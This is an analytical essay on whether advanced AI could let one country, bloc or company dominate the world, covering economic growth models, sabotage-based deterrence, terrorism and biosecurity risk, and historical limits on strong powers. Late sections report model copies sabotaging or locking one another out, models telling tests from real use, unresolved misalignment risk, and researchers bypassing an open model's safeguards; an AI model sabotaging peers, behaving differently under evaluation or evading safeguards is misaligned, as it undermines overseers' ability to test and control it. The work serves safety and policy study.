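This means that 1 ÷ *Y* falls by the same amount each year for every economy. When the larger actor grows from 60 to 120, its 1 ÷ *Y* falls from 1/60 to 1/120, a drop of 1/120. Over the same period, the smaller actor's 1 ÷ *Y* also falls by 1/120, from 1/40 to 1/60, so the smaller actor grows from 40 to 60. The table assumes that the larger actor's first doubling takes ten years.

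| Year | Larger actor | Smaller actor | Larger actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 17.5 | 480 | 96 | 83% |
| 18.75 | 960 | 107 | 90% |

The formula gives the larger actor infinite output by year 20, so it must become inaccurate before then. The leader's final share depends on how long this kind of growth lasts.

Davidson expects such growth because AI and robots could do the work of people. An economy cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but it could turn it into robots and computers, which would produce more output and then more robots. One country would end up with nearly everything only if output eventually doubled every couple of years, compared with about every 30 years in recent history. Davidson thinks much faster doubling is possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to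 speed up growth significantly.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

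Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, so one that left the world market would lose a lot of output. America, for instance, would have to learn to make the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output before the break would still do so afterwards, and if its economy then doubled every year, it could recover the loss in less than two years. It could also withdraw gradually, or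 use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously as an obstacle, because American companies would have strong reasons to sell their products to the countries that would copy them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it helped, say, German engineers to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely form a bloc and extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

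Delays in copying matter more when growth is fast. If a follower is three years behind the leader and both economies double every 30 years, the follower's output is about 7 percent lower. If both double every year, it is 88 percent lower.

In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, someone who helped write AI 2027, the scenario that Buterin criticised, argued that the spread of technology to other countries would hardly matter. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, people elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart its products and understand them. A six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead at normal speed, enough for even a small country such as Israel to outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

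Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it. The two had partly been imagining different situations, and they agreed that copying would be slow if only one country had very capable AI. Davidson still thought that companies like ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return for their cooperation, and that other governments could tax whatever foreign companies made within their borders. His critic expected the leader to find ways around such companies, if necessary by stealing their data.

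The kind of AI progress also matters. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if AI improves mainly by writing better AI software, power will probably become concentrated in one country or company. If progress also depends on better chips and more factories, power would probably be spread more widely, because many countries and industries contribute to those.

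A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Potential members who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country took control of most of the rest while it was ahead, others could later match its technology and still have far less energy. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources, since the others would have strong reasons to resist.

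Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else, and the world has about $400 trillion worth. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year, but now finds a fast enough pace more plausible. Governments would also have to leave the company alone throughout.

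### Sabotage as a check on the leader

Davidson's calculations leave out military intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would intervene before anyone got so far ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state might secretly corrupt a rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. It would fear that the rival might either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

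Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use this vulnerability to keep the peace. Each state would make clear what would provoke it, start with minor forms of sabotage, and let other states inspect its data centres.

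In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has advantages that sabotage lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for an attack. Sabotage may also fail or delay a project only until its owner rebuilds, and it may provoke retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance, since rivals could steal the leader's models or protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate.

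Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading because sabotage, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, is meant to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. They propose drawing the line where large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. Most forecasts, they say, put the time from there to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. Even if the threat of sabotage didn't stop a determined state, that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

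The Iranian example shows that strong states sometimes sabotage weaker ones. To check a leader, a weaker state has to sabotage a stronger one, which is much more dangerous. Truman decided against attacking the Soviet atomic programme even when the United States was stronger and had a nuclear monopoly.

The smaller actor is most able to resist at the start, when it has the least evidence that it needs to. In the table of growing economies, its output is two-thirds of the leader's at first, half after ten years and a fifth after 17.5 years. A country that outgrows the others through trade and investment also never has to do anything that looks like an attack.

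Any plan of this kind requires states to know how far their rivals have got. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, points out that such a plan assumes a stage of progress that outsiders can detect while they can still stop what comes next. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, argues that detecting rivals' progress is harder than he and his colleagues admit.

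In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible. He points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the policy would make war more likely, because each side would watch the other for a moment of danger that nobody could identify with confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create this fear with or without their proposal. They are probably right, but that doesn't show that threats would reduce the fear.

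Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they spread out and protect their own systems so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first, and propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of very capable AI, whoever builds it.

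Another RAND report from 2026 suggests that the country that wins the AI race might not stay ahead. If advanced AI causes serious accidents that spread through infrastructure and supply chains, a country that came second but recovers faster could overtake the winner.

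## Whether a dominant actor can also prevent catastrophic harm

A country that outgrew every rival would still face people who have no hope of overtaking it and only want to hurt it. Much of what protects a strong state from other states doesn't work against small groups.

The limits of deterrence are the clearest example of why a dominant actor may be unable to prevent catastrophic harm. The threat of losing its cities can deter a government from attacking a nuclear power, but a group without a country has none to lose, and its members may intend to die in the attack. The victim also has to know whom to punish, which is difficult if a disease breaks out and nobody claims responsibility. The US National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* describes deterring biological attacks as increasingly challenging and finds that the United States has no overall strategy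 for it. A large country also can't guard every target, because it has many thousands of crowded places and an attacker needs only one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

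His main example is an imaginary history with "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist who discovered the easy method would want to keep it secret, but could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world, and sooner or later people would start destroying cities.

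Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

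A few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still let them threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work, most cities would probably survive, but if the same work could produce a disease capable of killing billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

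Other black balls would tempt governments rather than individuals, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker. A dominant state could help with these. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough to restrain other states. But restraining governments does not stop individuals, who could live in any country, including the superpower.

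### Surveillance and the objections to it

Bostrom thinks states might need to watch everybody all the time to stop individuals from causing catastrophic harm. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Governments might have only days to respond to a dangerous discovery, so they would have to build the system in advance, though they could leave it mostly switched off.

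Bostrom does not recommend this outright. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also accepts that such a system could help despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, and the system flags all of them but also one innocent person in a thousand. Worldwide, it would flag about 8,000 plotters and 8 million innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after losing a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of at most one in 10,000.

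Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, objects that the centre is often the source of the risk. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and expects militaries to be the most likely cause of any disaster with superintelligent AI. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 fit his argument. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US government's biodefence programme sent them, though a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

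### How small risks add up

Even without an easy weapon, a large number of small risks can produce a large one. Suppose 100 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.999^(100 × 10) ≈ 63%

If a dominant actor removes nine groups in ten, the chance falls to 9.5 percent. But over a century, the ten remaining groups would bring it back to 63 percent, and new groups may form in the meantime.

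The formula assumes that the groups are equally dangerous and that their chances are independent, so that knowing whether one group succeeded would not change our estimate for another. The next table relaxes each assumption in turn but keeps the average chance per group at 0.1 percent a year.

| Assumption | Ten-year risk from 100 groups | Ten-year risk from the ten that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent groups | 63% | 9.5% |
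| 90 weak groups (0.02% a year each) and ten strong ones (0.82%), and only the strong ones remain | 63% | 56% |
| A one-in-ten chance that a suitable weapon is feasible, and a 1% yearly chance for each group if it is | 10% | 6.3% |

The middle row is the most worrying for a dominant actor, because the police usually catch careless groups first. In the bottom row, the groups' chances all depend on the same unknown fact. This lowers the total risk, but it also means that removing groups achieves much less.

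Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten, halving the residual covers about a tenth of the range. If the scale spans six powers of ten, it covers about a twentieth. By the same reasoning, removing nine in ten of these people would reduce the risk by between a sixth and a third.

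### The record of terrorism

Attackers can cause damage worth far more than they spend. The staff of the 9/11 Commission found that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 on the attacks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the cost to New York City at $33 billion to $36 billion by June 2002, counting lost earnings, property damage and clean-up. The damage in that city alone was therefore at least 66,000 times what the plotters spent. The wars that followed cost the United States far more, but it fought them partly by choice.

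Al-Qaeda could have afforded many more such attacks. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the commission staff's estimate that the group had about $30 million a year, enough for at least 60 plots of this size. The group never managed another on that scale. The method depended on surprise, and that same morning passengers on the fourth plane fought back after hearing about the others by phone. The United States also drove al-Qaeda out of its bases in Afghanistan within months.

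Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, achieved much less despite having far more money. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and by some estimates its assets were worth about $1 billion. It tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

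Aum, however, is a discouraging case for policing. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and the sect remained free to attack Tokyo nearly nine months later. Japan had an effective government and very little crime, but it did not stop a large organisation that had already killed people.

Very deadly terrorist attacks are rare. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. About half killed nobody, and only a few killed more than a thousand people. No terrorist attack has come close to killing a million.

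This record makes the example of 100 groups look too pessimistic for the recent past. If 100 independent groups had each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of killing a million people, the chance of no such attack in the 55 years from 1971 to 2025 would have been only 0.4 percent. With ten groups it would have been 58 percent, so the record can rule out a very high risk but not a moderate one.

### Lack of ability or lack of intent

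Mass-casualty attacks may be rare partly because most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible. They usually want territory, the release of prisoners or a change of policy, and a massacre can drive away supporters. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that they wanted a large audience more than a high death toll, though he later thought some groups had changed.

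The other explanation is that they cannot do it. A group has to recruit skilled people, keep them loyal and do difficult work in secret, and Aum failed at much of this despite its money.

Whether ability or intent has been the main limit on catastrophic attacks matters because AI could supply expertise to people who lack it. If the limit has been ability, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence that they will stay rare once they are easier to carry out. If it has been intent, better tools should make less difference.

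Both explanations are probably right, but about different groups. Most terrorists have had no use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately on a huge scale. But Bostrom points out that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Those two groups had the motive, so it was their lack of ability that protected people. That is a reason to take the spread of ability seriously, even if very few groups would ever use it.

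### Whether attack has the advantage in biology

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may increase it. The study, by Casey Aveggio and others at RAND, identifies five asymmetries, which Stephen Turner summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

Four of them favour attackers. One is the speed at which disease spreads, which Amodei also stresses. Preparing for an outbreak costs far more than causing one. Defenders have to prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose. Attackers can fail and try again, but a single failure of defence could be disastrous. Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and scientific knowledge, though this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

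*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, also argues that attackers have the advantage, mainly because of speed. But a list of asymmetries doesn't show how large the advantage is, and some of them are debatable. An attacker who fails may not get to try again, because they may be arrested or killed by the experiment. Spending on vaccines and hospitals also protects people from natural diseases, so it isn't purely a cost of defence.

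The evidence on AI is mixed too. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early studies found that AI helped novices little or no more than the internet did, but a later one found that it helped them substantially on harmless stand-in tasks. Novices would still have to obtain materials and equipment and do the physical work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the danger depends on users' expertise, intentions and access to laboratories as well as AI's capabilities. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) point out in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI can also improve detection and crisis response.

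Some precautions would make attacks harder without requiring surveillance of everyone. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse dangerous requests. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the riskiest biological data, though this would make research somewhat less open. These measures work best if every country adopts them, because an attacker will look for the least careful supplier.

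### Favouring defensive technology

Buterin's alternative to surveillance is to make attacks less harmful. He calls it d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". People would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and avoid those that give more power to a central authority. His examples from biology include air filters, cheap tests and vaccines that many laboratories could make. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but doubts that this is enough if defence remains much harder than attack.

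For a disease, the aim is to get the average number of people each patient infects below one. Suppose each patient would normally infect four others. If cleaner air prevents half of these infections, the average falls to two. If 60 percent of patients then stay at home and infect nobody, it falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks.

Unlike policing, such defences work against groups that nobody has identified, and against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. In the example of 100 groups, defences that cut each group's chance of causing a catastrophe by 90 percent would reduce the ten-year risk to 9.5 percent, the same level as finding and removing 90 of the groups would.

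The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* objects that a defence against one attack can encourage another. In its invented example, a country builds a wall that no army can cross. A neighbour with biological weapons had never used them because it feared the disease would spread back over the border, and the wall removes that fear. The essay concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy than on inventions. The example is a good warning about defences that protect only one side, but cleaner air in schools and offices seems unlikely to encourage an attack.

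Governments and companies may also lack the incentive to build defences. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, doubts that a culture of building only defensive technology would survive if people had strong reasons to build something else. Even the richest state may neglect its defences. Factories for mRNA vaccines can switch to a vaccine for a new disease by changing only the RNA sequence, which makes them unusually useful against an unexpected disease. Yet the US health department ended about $500 million of funding for mRNA research in August 2025 (War on the Rocks, 2026).

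The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligent AI may be only a few years away. If so, the world can't build all these defences first and also has to slow down the dangerous technology. He would start with legal liability for people who use AI to do harm, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give those owners a reason to secure it.

If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved them every week. The approval would have to cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own. But the major powers would have to agree to this before the emergency, and Bostrom warns that such agreements can take decades.

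## Which historical limits on the strong would still bind advanced AI

International control over AI chips would be a limit that governments chose to put on themselves, whereas the limits on strong actors in the past were mostly ones that nobody had designed. Their voters lost patience, their rivals copied them, and the people they conquered were hard to govern. Advanced AI would probably weaken several of these limits, though to different extents.

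### War-weary publics

Great powers have often given up small wars because people at home no longer thought the wars were worth the sacrifice, much of which was soldiers' lives. A state that sent machines instead could go on fighting for years without conscription and with few deaths among its own soldiers.

American drone strikes give some idea of what this would be like. The United States carried out about 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. No American pilot was at risk, and the campaign met much less opposition at home than the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did. Drones made the war easier to continue, but they did not defeat the Taliban, who had their refuge in Pakistan, or make the war much easier to win.

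The limit that casualties place on strong states will probably weaken a good deal, mainly for democracies. Some autocracies can already ignore it, as Russia has by fighting on in Ukraine despite enormous casualties. Other reasons for restraint would remain, such as the fear of war with another great power.

### Knowing who the enemy is

Modern armies have often fought insurgents without knowing who supported them. AI can translate intercepted calls, recognise faces and compare more records than any human staff could read.

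False alarms also matter less here than in a worldwide search for a few mass murderers, because insurgents are more common. Suppose a district of 100,000 people contains 500 insurgents, and a system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everybody else. It flags 450 insurgents and 995 innocent people. An army that arrested everyone on the list would make many new enemies, but nearly a third of its prisoners would be insurgents, so the arrests would be far better targeted than punishing whole villages.

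Insurgents would adapt, either by avoiding electronic communication or by feeding the system lies. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a house in Pakistan with no telephone or internet connection. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how AI handles lies, in which an agent chose between routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of some older models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. The agent could catch a lie because the sources' reports overlapped, but an army often has only one informant in a village and cannot check reports against each other in this way.

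AI should therefore weaken this limit most in cities full of phones and cameras, and least in places like rural Afghanistan.

### How fast AI spreads

Rivals have usually copied the leader's technology eventually, and AI is spreading quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. The best American models are closed and stay on their developers' servers.

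Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, including one from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate for cyber abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Comparison | Lag in months | What the lag is worth in task length |
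|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 | 1.8 times |
| Open and closed models, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2.2 times |
| Open and closed models, cyber only, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4–7 | 2.2–3.8 times |
| Open and closed models, cyber only, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 | 3.2–3.8 times |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, range 4–14 | 3.8 times, range 2.2–15 |

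The last column shows what each lag would be worth at the current pace of progress on software tasks. It uses an estimate from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR found that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model has to succeed half the time. A six-month lag is therefore worth a factor of

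2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a rival six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants democracies to lock in, their models would manage tasks 10 to 100 times as long as their rivals' models could.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6.

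However, tests may exaggerate how much a lag matters in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled only every eight months, the leader could complete tasks 1.7 times as long as a rival six months behind.

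A country whose models can do tasks three times as long as a rival's could have a small advantage, or a decisive one if the longer tasks include something like designing a better weapon, so strength doesn't rise in proportion to task length.

A lag also gives little protection against harm. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but a US government institute also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Defenders had used the five months to find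 more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but had fixed far fewer.

The same case appears in a November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Six months is only slightly shorter than the lag Barry found, but the two figures measure different things, because the chairmen count from the announcement of one model, while Barry compares scores on an index.

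The chairmen also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. They say American companies then adopt the Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's three examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

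Chips are much harder to copy than models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American firms need a licence to supply Zhipu, which is on a government blacklist. Zhipu still built GLM-5.3. But a country with ten times as many chips as another can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be without the controls.

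A lag of the same length puts followers further behind if the leader speeds up. METR looked for such a speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the other leading developers have sped up as much, four months now bring as much progress as eight did before.

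In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

Diffusion still limits a leader in AI, and AI has spread faster than dreadnoughts or atomic bombs did. Diffusion seems to spread dangerous abilities more effectively than it helps rivals catch up. These estimates of diffusion exclude any model that a developer keeps entirely to itself. A leader that stopped selling access to its best models would be harder to copy but would lose the income from them.

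### Coalitions against the leader

Rivals who fear a leading power sometimes unite in time to stop it, as they did against Napoleon, but sometimes they wait too long, as the states facing Qin did. Rapid AI progress would leave rivals less time to unite.

So far, no alliance has formed against the United States over AI, and some of the countries that could most easily slow the US down have helped it. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, tightened their own controls on exports that China needed.

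China's response looks more like quiet balancing. The House Homeland Security Committee report notes that the Chinese government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Companies that build on cheap Chinese models have less need for American ones. But the chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so other countries may not have this alternative for long.

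AI could make alliances more useful once they form. Britain had to pay Napoleon's enemies year after year, whereas a state could give an ally a copy of its best model in an afternoon, though the ally would still need chips to run it. Overall, coalitions will probably limit a leader less than before if it pulls ahead within months, and about as much as before if it takes decades.

### Governing people

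Conquerors have always needed many people to run what they conquered. In the 1930s Britain could govern some 350 million people in India with a senior civil service of roughly a thousand because a great many Indians worked as clerks, policemen and soldiers. Gandhi's non-cooperation campaigns were an attempt to withdraw that help.

AI can already do much of a clerk's work. If robots could also do police work, people could no longer bring a government to a halt by refusing to work for it, but that is still some way off. Drones have made a wide strip of Ukraine almost impassable, yet soldiers still have to occupy each village. For now, governments need people's cooperation almost as much as they used to, and how long that lasts depends more on progress in robotics than in language models.

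AI may also make conquest less attractive. Qin and Rome wanted land largely for the taxes and soldiers its people provided. An economy that ran on machines would have more use for energy and minerals than for taxpayers and soldiers. A dominant state might therefore not bother to govern most foreigners, who would escape occupation but have little to bargain with.

### Whether copies of one model stay united

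Many strong sides have been weaker than they looked because their members quarrelled, deserted or refused orders. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so a thousand of them might seem likely to work together better than any army.

AI systems can already get a thousand agents doing useful work together in little more than a day, and few human organisations could do the same with a thousand new members. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first such proof, in September, took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days.

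But the conditions were unusually favourable. The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. A computer checked every proof, so no agent had to trust another's work. Nobody was trying to stop them. Early attempts in the September project had failed because the agents lost track of each other's work.

In other experiments, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make and divided the relevant facts among them. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time.

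Identical training did not prevent conflict either. When three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce. With two older models, most either ended with one copy locking the others out or did not end. Newer models seem to be getting better at cooperating, but the copies need a shared goal to unite them, and whoever instructs them has to supply it.

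The copies' similarity is also a danger to the side that uses them. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of changing sides, independently of the others. About ten will, which is a small loss for the army. If 1,000 copies of a model all react in the same way, the average is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that they all change sides at once and otherwise none do. Real copies would differ somewhat because they would be in different situations. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe alone, and that failures may be correlated across copies.

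Developers cannot yet rule out such failures. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and they found the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report, but their reason for agreeing is not very reassuring, because it will get weaker as models improve. Testing is also getting harder because, Bengio and colleagues report, models more often distinguish tests from real use.

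An army of AI agents would probably suffer less from desertion and rivalry than a human army, but it would be more vulnerable to a single failure that affects all of it. A state could reduce that risk by using models from several developers, though this would make the army somewhat less unified.

### Mammoths, moa and rats

All the wars and empires in the historical record involved humans competing with other humans. One side could have a hundred times the material power of the other, but both had much the same brains. The nearest comparison for a larger difference in intelligence is between humans and other species.

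About two-thirds of the genera of large land mammals, including the mammoths, disappeared between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where people settled around 1300 and wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds, within about two centuries. There were probably only a few thousand settlers, who hunted for food and had no plan to exterminate anything.

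Rats and pathogens have done much better, partly because they breed so fast. An elephant population grows by at most about 7 percent a year, so hunters who kill more than that every year will eventually wipe it out. If rats with plenty of food can multiply tenfold in a year, exterminators have to kill more than nine in ten each year to shrink the population. Rats are also small, hide well and live on what people throw away.

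People can beat pests and diseases if they try hard enough. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poison over South Georgia, a large island in the South Atlantic, and it has been free of rats since. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, but a worldwide vaccination campaign ended it in the 1970s. Rats survive in New York partly because nobody cares enough to pay to remove them all, and some insurgents survived for a similar reason.

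The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can permanently displace others, even by accident, without controlling everything that lives. It also shows that a weaker species can survive and do great damage without ever threatening to take charge. Amodei's war between humans and mice illustrates both points. Mice lose nearly every encounter with people but still live almost everywhere people do.

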